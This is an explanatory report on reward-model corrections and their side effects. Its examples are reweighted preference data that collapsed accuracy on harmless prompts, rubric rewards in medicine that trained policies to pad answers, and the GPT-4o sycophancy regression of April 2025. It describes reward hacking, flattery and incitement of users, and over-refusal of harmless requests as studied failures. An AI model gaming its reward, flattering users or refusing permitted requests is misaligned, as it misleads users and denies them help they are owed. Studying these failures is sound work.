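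The published results for the closest comparable method, *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), are not detailed enough to rule out a similar problem. *SteerRM* leaves the reward model's parameters unchanged and suppresses a few internal features that respond to Markdown formatting. On average across six reward models, hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points and safety accuracy fell by 0.8. However, the main results combine the two safety categories into one score. The largest drop in that score, from 96.5% to 95.0%, was for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Based on that model's original RM-Bench results, its average accuracy on harmless prompts could have fallen by about seven points at most, and by that much only if its accuracy on prompts that should be refused had risen to 100%.

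### Tracing the fall to 2,112 training pairs

Each weight belongs to a specific training pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the pairs responsible. They suspected that an intervention against length would do the most harm on pairs where the better response is a full answer and the worse one is a brief refusal. They searched the training data for refusals, using a list of phrases like "I cannot help", and compared the average weights.

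| Which response is a refusal | Pairs | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68,510 | 0.989 |
| Chosen only | 2,384 | 0.962 |
| Both | 148 | 0.877 |
| Rejected only | 3,466 | 0.514 |
| Rejected only, chosen more than twice as long | 2,112 | 0.270 |
| Rejected only, chosen up to twice as long | 587 | 0.665 |
| Rejected only, chosen no longer | 767 | 1.070 |

The 2,112 pairs with a short rejected refusal had a mean weight of 0.270, compared with 0.966 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter of them, about 577, had negative weights, so retraining taught the reward model to prefer the refusal in those pairs. In one of the 2,112 pairs, the user asks how two characters in a story could quietly put out a campfire. The chosen response describes how, and the rejected one is a refusal.

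Nearly all of these pairs came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, which supplied 1,956 of them. All but one of the 1,956 had prompts that WildGuard classes as harmless. They closely resemble RM-Bench's Easy comparisons for harmless prompts, which pair a detailed answer with a short refusal. The reward model had therefore lost much of the training data that taught it the distinction it later failed to make.

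Length explains about 60% of the gap between 0.270 and the overall mean weight. Among pairs where the rejected response was not a refusal but the chosen one was still more than twice as long, the mean weight was 0.560. The Easy target probably explains some of the rest. The team aimed to raise the Easy loss across all of RM-Bench, including the harmless prompts. Pairs that teach a reward model to prefer an answer over a short refusal lower that loss, so the calculation would reduce their weight.

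The weights also reflect more than length across the whole dataset. Their correlation with the difference in word count between the chosen and rejected answers was fairly weak, at −0.228. In one run, weights based on length alone, with a matching overall scale, raised Hard accuracy by 30.0 points but cut Easy accuracy by 41.3 and the RewardBench 2 average by 9.4. But formatting seems to have played little part, since the correlations between the weights and features such as bullet points or headings nearly vanished among pairs of similar length.

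To test the diagnosis, Wang and colleagues set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1, kept all the other new weights and retrained five times. On the harmless prompts, the drop in accuracy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points on Easy and from 16.8 to 4.5 on Normal. Resetting the weights of under 3% of the training pairs thus removed about 70% of the drop. The overall gain on Hard comparisons rose slightly, from 14.2 to 14.6 points, and the RewardBench 2 average stayed the same.

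This is good evidence that the low weights on these pairs caused most of the damage. A comparison run that restored the weights of 2,112 other pairs with long chosen answers would strengthen it, since some of the recovery could come from weakening the overall intervention against length. The remaining fall of 13.3 points may have a similar cause, because more than 10,000 other pairs with much longer chosen answers still had reduced weights.

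The partly repaired model also shows that category averages can mislead. Its accuracy on the harmless prompts was 83.0% on Easy, 87.7% on Normal and 92.8% on Hard. The average, 87.8%, was the same as the original reward model's, so someone checking only by category would have concluded that the model had fully recovered.

### Fifteen targets instead of three

The original three targets applied the same correction to every domain, although some needed more than others. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy, a sign of reliance on style, closed almost exactly in chat, from 60.6 points to −0.4. In maths it narrowed from 67.3 to 42.1, and in code it hardly changed. On the harmless prompts the gap had been only 21.4 points, and the correction overshot to −36.9.

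Wang and colleagues therefore set separate targets for each of the five categories on each of the three splits. In every category, they aimed to raise the Easy loss, lower the Hard loss by the same amount and leave the Normal loss unchanged. The desired changes were the same size for maths and the two safety categories, 1.5 times that size for chat and twice that size for code. They also raised α to 350.

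The table compares the four reward models. Accuracies are in per cent, and the total for the version with restored pairs is calculated from its Easy, Normal and Hard results.

| Reward model | Harmless prompts, Easy | Harmless prompts, Normal | Harmless prompts, Hard | All prompts, Hard | RM-Bench total | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
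| Three targets | 52.2 | 75.4 | 89.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Three targets, 2,112 pairs restored | 83.0 | 87.7 | 92.8 | 57.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 94.6 | 93.2 | 84.7 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With fifteen targets, accuracy on the harmless prompts fell by only 1.7 points on Easy comparisons and rose on Normal and Hard. The 2,112 pairs now had a similar spread of weights to the rest of the dataset, although nobody had singled them out. The overall gain on Hard comparisons was smaller, at 10.2 points. Chat gained 12.1 points on Hard instead of 36.0, while maths gained 22.7 instead of 13.7. Code still gained only 2.1 points, despite having the largest target.

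However, the average on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4. Meeting fifteen targets required a more drastic reweighting, which swapped the answers in 18.1% of the pairs, compared with 5.3% before. It also reduced the weights of pairs from Magpie Ultra, which supplies 30% of the dataset. Wang and colleagues found these pairs generally useful, but the pairs improved Easy accuracy more than Hard accuracy. Giving less weight to useful training data might explain part of the fall, though the team did not test this.

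Wang and colleagues give only the average for RewardBench 2, so readers also can't tell which abilities suffered. A fall of 4.3 points could mean a similar loss in all six domains or a loss of about 26 points in one. The fifteen-target version has the best RM-Bench total of the four, but a developer would need the six separate scores before choosing it over the version with restored pairs.

### Untested effects on a policy

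Wang and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these reward models. The collapse on harmless prompts suggests that the three-target version would encourage over-refusal and short answers, but the size of the collapse doesn't measure how strong that effect would be. The team reports accuracies but not the margins needed to apply the formula for the optimal policy. The effect would also depend on how often the starting policy refused harmless requests.

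Neither benchmark is an independent test, because the team used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure the outcome, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets and α. The theory behind the weights holds only for small changes, and the actual changes were large. Wang and colleagues accept that the theory gives the direction of the intervention and that they had to find the right strength by trial. Estimating the pairs' individual effects took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips.

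To avoid repeating this work for each model, the team reused the weights from Gemma 2 9B to train other reward models. With three targets, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The totals changed by about one point or less. These results are not broken down by domain, so they do not show whether the safety failure carried over. It probably did for the Gemma models, because the reused weights include the low ones on the 2,112 pairs.

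There is some evidence from a related experiment about what correcting for length can do to a policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score:

reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens) / 100.

With λ = 8, an answer that is 100 tokens longer loses 8 points. The team ran training four times at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the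 penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging adds words, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The policy then exploits confidence instead of length. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals, and they changed the reward directly rather than retraining the reward model, so their result does not predict how Wang and colleagues' reward models would behave. It does show that removing one bias can harm a policy in an area the correction was not meant to affect.

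They also re-examined a published correction that estimates how a reward model's scores depend on length and subtracts the effect. The correction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to AlpacaEval's prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, while all five favoured longer ones on the maths problems in GSM8K. The near-zero overall figure had masked these opposing biases. One of the reward models also became 3.6 points worse at choosing correct GSM8K answers in best-of-N selection.

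Lamparth and colleagues then proved that no score computed only from a fixed benchmark can certify that a correction has worked. In their construction, the reward model, the correction and the benchmark data stay the same, and only the starting policy varies. With one starting policy, the correction improves the answers without side effects. With a second, it improves them but shifts another bias. With a third, it shifts another bias without improving them, and with a fourth, it makes them worse. The benchmark results are identical in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer.

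The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. A domain-by-domain check is still useful, since it revealed a serious error in Wang and colleagues' reward model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend gathering evidence that a correction is safe by using the reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two starting policies. They advise tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) as well as answer quality. None of the 30 published bias-correction studies they reviewed reported enough evidence to show that the correction had worked without side effects.

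### Domain reweighting in RM-OPD

A domain can also lose influence without anyone changing the weights of its training pairs. In *RM-OPD*, released in October 2026, Su, Pan and colleagues trained generative reward models to judge maths, code and safety. They first trained a separate specialist for each domain. A single student model then wrote its own judgements, and the relevant specialist provided a training signal for every token, positive if the specialist assigned the token a higher probability than the student did and negative if it assigned a lower one.

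The three domains supplied equal numbers of prompts, but judgements about maths were much longer. Averaged over tokens, maths therefore had more influence on training than code and safety combined. Su and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each domain's training signal by

target share of tokens / actual share of tokens.

The target was one third for each domain. The multipliers were recalculated for every small batch, so those below are typical values based on the overall token shares. Each domain's accuracy is the average, in per cent, over four benchmark subsets.

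| Domain | Share of tokens | Typical multiplier | Accuracy with reweighting | Accuracy without | Change without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 63.3% | 0.53 | 86.02 | 86.11 | +0.1 |
| Code | 22.0% | 1.52 | 73.85 | 70.42 | −3.4 |
| Safety | 14.8% | 2.26 | 78.60 | 76.13 | −2.5 |
| Average | | | 79.49 | 77.55 | −1.9 |

Without the reweighting, which roughly halved the weight of maths, code and safety lost accuracy while maths stayed the same. Maths evidently did not need the extra influence. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, reducing the weight of a small group of pairs removed most of what the reward model had learned about one kind of prompt. Here, the length of the maths judgements had a similar but milder effect on two whole domains, code and safety.

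The result for code is less certain than it looks, because most of the 3.4-point fall comes from JudgeBench, which has only 73 coding items. The reward model got 50 of them right with reweighting and 43 without. On Themis, which has 8,866 coding items, accuracy was slightly higher without reweighting. Accuracy pooled over all the coding items would have fallen by only about half a point.

The largest change in safety was measured on more data. Without reweighting, the number of correct judgements on the 450 safety prompts in RewardBench 2 fell from 316 to 288. The reward model therefore became more likely to prefer a harmful answer, the opposite of the failure in Wang and colleagues' experiment. On RM-Bench, safety accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.4%, but Su and colleagues combine its two safety categories into one score, so their results don't show whether reweighting changed how the reward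 model treats harmless prompts. They also did not train a policy with either version.

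## Medical consultation: a reward that raised coverage and lowered appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tests a reward on edited answers and, unlike Wang and colleagues' debiasing experiment, also measures the policies trained on it. The policies answer medical questions, and the reward is a rubric (a checklist of criteria) instead of a model trained on preference pairs. After training, the answers covered more of the points in such rubrics but were much less appropriate for the person asking.

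### How a rubric reward works

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own list of criteria, with a weight for each. During training, a language model acting as judge reads the policy's answer and marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). In the commonest version, the reward is

reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights.

A preference reward model gives a score without reasons. With a rubric, a person or a language model writes the criteria in advance, so a developer can see which ones an answer met. Both methods reduce an answer to one number, so accuracy and margin are calculated the same way. Gunjal and colleagues measured the accuracy of rubric judges on 3,027 pairs, each with a clinician-approved answer and a deliberately worsened copy. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, tested rubric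 rewards on separate parts of RewardBench and other benchmarks. They found that higher accuracy did not necessarily lead to a better policy.

A rubric total can also hide a failure, because points for minor criteria can make up for missing an important one. One training prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, saying that the pain followed the accident is worth 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain is worth 7. Suppose one answer lists the warning signs but omits the other two items, and an otherwise equal answer does the reverse. The first answer is safer, but its margin over the second is (10 − 15)/233, or about −0.02.

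### Coverage rose while appropriateness fell

The team trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on medical prompts and rubrics from RubricHub, a public dataset. They ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 300 steps with three random seeds, sampling eight answers to each of 64 prompts per step. A model called Doubao-mini judged whether the answers met the rubric criteria.

The team evaluated the policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which are similar to the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that practising clinicians wrote and the team kept out of training. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers on both sets of criteria.

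For Qwen3-4B, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, with the three seeds ending between 24.3 and 28.4. For Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early in training. When the team repeated the 4B runs and scored them every 50 steps, appropriateness had dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first check.

The average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", one trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

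The team also had judges compare pairs of anonymous answers without a rubric. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as decided only if the judge preferred the same answer both times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of the decided medical pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 13.2 points.

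*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had reported the same reversal in May, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts, but judges without it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. In *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the policy trained on a standard rubric reward won only 3.1% of comparisons with the same starting model.

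All three studies used RubricHub's medical rubrics, so the problem may be worse with these rubrics than with others. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that training on human-written medical rubrics shortened the average answer from 683 to 425 tokens, but cautions that short answers can still exploit a reward.

### Testing the reward with edited answers

The team measured the reward's weaknesses without training a policy. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of edit at a time, and scored the edited answers with the training reward. The table shows the average change in reward, multiplied by 100. The last column is for ProRubric, the team's replacement reward.

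| Edit | Criteria added up | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +3.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When an edit makes an answer worse, the original is the chosen answer and the edited version is the rejected one, so the margin is the original's reward minus the edited version's. Recommending a needless test gives a margin of −0.003, and deleting the key advice gives +0.009. Neither margin is larger than the effect of a harmless paraphrase, so the reward gave the policy almost no incentive to avoid these mistakes.

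Naming an item without analysis gives a clearly negative margin of −0.073. If the effects add, an answer that names an item but loses its key advice would score 6.4 points higher than the better answer, a margin of −0.064. This gap is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but if the sampled answers otherwise score alike, GRPO's rescaling can turn it into a full-strength update toward the worse answer.

In another version of the test, the team added correct, relevant but unrequested material to the answers. The reward rose by 22.7 points, while the share of answers that passed a separate redundancy check fell by 25 points. Both results suggested that training would lead to long answers with the important advice buried in them, and the trained policies did produce such answers.

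However, the test was not a blind forecast, because the team chose edits that mirrored the behaviour of trained policies. Tests on the untrained model also don't account for training settings. *SimHack* (2026) shows that changing the learning rate or the number of sampled answers can markedly alter how reward hacking develops, even from the same starting policy.

The same approach works for a preference reward model. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the chosen answer to neutralise features such as formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, then checks whether the margin over the unchanged rejected answer has fallen below zero. With either kind of reward, it makes sense to report each kind of edit separately, because a single accuracy figure could hide a kind of damage that the judge usually misses. Gunjal and colleagues' worsened answers, for example, included medical errors, missing safety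 warnings and a colder tone.

### Grouping the criteria

ProRubric sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or explaining the likely causes. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

reward = total weight of the fully satisfied groups / total weight of all groups.

A language model writes the groups once, before training, and adds a failure clause to each. The clause names something that forfeits the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. For the car accident prompt, the emergency group has 59 of the 233 points, so a response with any failure there loses 25% of the maximum reward, compared with 4% for omitting the warning signs under the original reward.

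The table compares ProRubric with other changes to the reward for Qwen3-4B. Scores are averages over three seeds, apart from the untrained model's.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Added up, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
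| Added up, plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

ProRubric improved coverage over the original reward and raised appropriateness by 10.8 points, but its policy's appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. ProRubric adds up points from different groups, so the policy could still gain reward by writing more. In blind comparisons between this policy and the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually chose the policy, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80.2% of decided pairs.

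In medicine, asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well as ProRubric and didn't require regrouping the criteria. The results are therefore stronger evidence for moving away from separate points for each criterion than for using strict groups. Strict groups can also weaken the training signal. Putting all the criteria into one group gave all eight answers the same reward on about two thirds of the prompts, so GRPO could learn nothing from those prompts.

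The team blames adding up points, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues blame what rubrics leave out. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The table supports both explanations. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion, rewarding a relevant answer suited to the user, recovered 8.2. That criterion closely resembles the clinicians' own, so appropriateness was no longer a fully held-out measure.

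An extra criterion may need a large weight to have much effect. The team's criterion was worth between a fifth and a half of all the others combined. When Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria, for necessity and factual correctness, the policy's win rate against the starting model rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. Using the harmonic mean of coverage and precision as the reward, where precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, raised the win rate to 68.0%. With this reward, an answer with very low precision scores low however many points it covers. Answers were 62% shorter than with the standard reward, while coverage fell from 35.7% to 32.5%.

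ProRubric's main measured weakness was on ResearchQA, a test of research questions that rewards broad coverage. It scored 61.1, against 62.9 for the original reward, because it sometimes left out niche methods. Its average over seven benchmarks was still higher, at 46.9 against 45.6. The team did not measure how much the judge cost to run during training.

### Science, dialogue and writing

The team trained separate policies for three other domains and scored all four with the same general criteria. The criteria are whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids redundant material and separates established claims from uncertain ones. The table shows changes from the untrained 4B model. The edit columns use the original reward.

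| Domain | Appropriateness, criteria added up | Appropriateness, ProRubric | Edit: name an item | Edit: add unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The edit test was a poor predictor of where appropriateness would fall. Adding unrequested material raised the reward almost as much in writing as in medicine, yet the writing policy's responses became more appropriate. The team suggests that this policy may have worked extra material into the text instead of appending it, but leaves the question open. In science, appropriateness fell even though naming an item earned no reward, because the criteria asked for derivations.

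The blind comparisons in science also show that an overall preference can hide a decline. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, but on the same prompts it scored that policy 12 to 13 points lower for appropriateness, mainly because the answers contained more redundant material. GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 90.3% of decided pairs.

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) tracked groups of criteria during training and found a similar split. In chat, the total rubric score kept rising while scores for conciseness fell. To correct this, they standardised each group's scores within a prompt and averaged the groups equally. Late in training, this raised the score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 67.4 to 72.5. The gain on HealthBench was smaller, from 53.8 to 55.7, which they link to the more even weights in medical rubrics. But even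 weights cannot make up for a missing criterion, and HealthBench's overall score might not show a fall in appropriateness.

### Language models as judges

Clinicians wrote the appropriateness criteria, but language models applied them, and the measured drop in appropriateness varied considerably by judge. After training on the original reward, Qwen3-4B's appropriateness fell by 28.1 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 according to GPT-5.6-luna and 8.2 according to Doubao-lite, which is related to the training judge. All three judges scored ProRubric's policy 6 to 11 points higher than the policy trained on the original reward.

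DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, which could have biased its scores in ProRubric's favour. When Doubao-lite wrote them instead, appropriateness changed by less than two points in the one seed tested. The controls that kept the original wording avoid this problem.

The team compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with physicians on 29,511 HealthBench judgements. Its agreement with the physicians' labels was 0.62 on a balanced F1 measure, close to the average physician's 0.65. On criteria about the complexity of responses, it scored only 0.45, compared with 0.57 for physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on the same judgements and, using its own version of the calculation, measured 0.698 for the model and 0.672 for physicians. Language models can apply these criteria about as consistently as individual physicians do. However, physicians often disagree with one another, and none of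 them graded the trained policies' answers.

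## GPT-4o in April 2025: a regression in a quality that was not being scored

A domain-by-domain check can find failures only in the domains it includes. In the medical experiments, a separate set of clinicians' criteria revealed a decline that the training rubrics missed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without an equivalent test for sycophancy, which includes flattery as well as agreement. The update did well in the company's tests, but OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

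OpenAI described the regression in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* in April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

### What changed in the reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once. These reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals affect how the trained model behaves.

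The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original reward scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes lowers that margin by 0.3. Either change alone leaves a margin of +0.2, but both together make it −0.1. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the candid answer by 7.4 with one change and by 0.37 with both. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would still see the candid answer score higher in each test.

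### Good test results and a warning from testers

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. None of the release tests, including those for personality, specifically tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users.

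OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with employees to report that the update was one of a handful of candidates that had scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. It also reports that users preferred the update's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

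OpenAI's A/B metrics include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so the A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward signal. A policy trained to earn more approval would probably do well on those ratings whether its answers had improved or only become more flattering.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some worried more about the change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and staff opened an internal channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable figures and launched the model because trial users had responded well. It later called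 this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Established facts and suspected causes

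OpenAI established that the update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, that training had included the new feedback signal, and that no release test tracked the problem. It was less sure of the cause, but its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed. It thought user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

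Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This fits OpenAI's first post, in which the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that isolates the cause, such as retraining the model without the thumbs signal.

OpenAI did not publish its reward models' scores, so outsiders can't tell whether a domain-by-domain check would have caught the sycophancy. A check of the primary reward model alone might have found no problem, since OpenAI believes that model's signal restrained sycophancy. A useful check would have had to compare candid and flattering answers to the same prompts, using the full combination of reward signals.

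### Testing the model for sycophancy

Measuring sycophancy in the updated model before release would have been the most direct safeguard. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a suitable test, adapted from earlier work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. A language model rates the same text on a five-point scale after the user says they like it, and again after the user says they dislike it. The average difference between the two ratings measures how much the user's opinion sways the model. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI was already working on one of its own before the update.

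A rating test alone would not cover everything that went wrong in April. A model could judge essays impartially and still encourage an angry user to act rashly, so a sycophancy domain also needs prompts from angry users. A developer who compares each update only with the one before could also miss a gradual rise in sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was itself among the updates that chief executive Sam Altman called too sycophantic.

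In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, who formerly worked on safety research at OpenAI, asks what sycophancy tests would have shown if the company had run them. Even a bad result would have had to outweigh the A/B test, which the testers' doubts had not done.

OpenAI said it would change its release process on both points, adding sycophancy evaluations and treating problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. For later updates, it would publish known limitations alongside improvements.

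By August 2025 OpenAI was testing its models for sycophancy and training against it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On an offline test where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The card gives no separate score for the withdrawn update, so these figures don't show how large the April regression was.

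Using a score in training makes it less useful as a test. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the offline results, GPT-5's results could have improved partly because it learned to make mistakes the grader misses.

OpenAI added more evaluation categories as it found more problems. In May, it acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card Sensitive Conversations* introduces an evaluation set for emotional reliance and reports results for a model update launched on 3 October.

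### Comparing reward models with human judgement

RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 have no domain devoted to sycophancy, so a developer has to test for it separately. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested sycophancy, along with length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness, in four reward models trained on Skywork's preference data.

For each of the five features, the team took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. Comparing these two versions, instead of the exaggerated version and the original, keeps side effects of rewriting from favouring one answer. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques.

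Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which answer was better. For each feature, skew is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the exaggerated answer higher, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. Skew alone can miss this disagreement, because a reward model and the human judges could each prefer the agreeable answer half the time, but in different pairs.

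Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features and exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. For sycophancy it was 40.6%, even though the reward models chose the agreeable answer slightly less often than people did. Three general language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who uses such a judge as the reward has particular reason to test for sycophancy.

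To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to exaggerate it, and fine-tuned the models on the new pairs. The changes below are in percentage points. The agreement column counts a unanimous human vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%.

| Feature | Agreement among people | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
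|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 85.7% | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | 77.3% | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 71.9% | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 74.1% | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | 80.7% | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell to 32.5%, but only the gains for vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. Miscalibration for sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, well within the margin of error. The team attributes the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models already favoured agreeable answers less than people did. RewardBench scores hardly changed, so a developer looking at the total score would have missed both the improvements and the possible setback.

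The human votes on sycophancy are a weak standard. They scored 74.1% on the agreement measure, while three people flipping coins would reach 75%, or somewhat less if some of them chose "tie", as the study allowed. Agreement may have been low partly because the team asked for rewrites that were not "over the top". People evidently did not agree on whether mild flattery made an answer worse, which may also be why thumbs-up ratings do little to prevent it. For a developer who wants to discourage sycophancy even when users like it, the fall in skew is progress, whatever happens to miscalibration.

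### Agreement with wrong answers in five reward models

Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty. Fein and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from four datasets and added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. They kept only the questions whose answers a reward model ranked correctly without the suggestion, so if the model then favours a wrong suggestion, the suggestion has changed a correct ranking. The table shows how often, in per cent, each reward model favoured the user's suggested answer, next to its RewardBench 2 score.

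| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | User wrong, all questions | User wrong, school maths (GSM8K) | User wrong, general knowledge (PlausibleQA) | User right, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4 | 30.8 | 51.0 | 11.7 | 89.3 |
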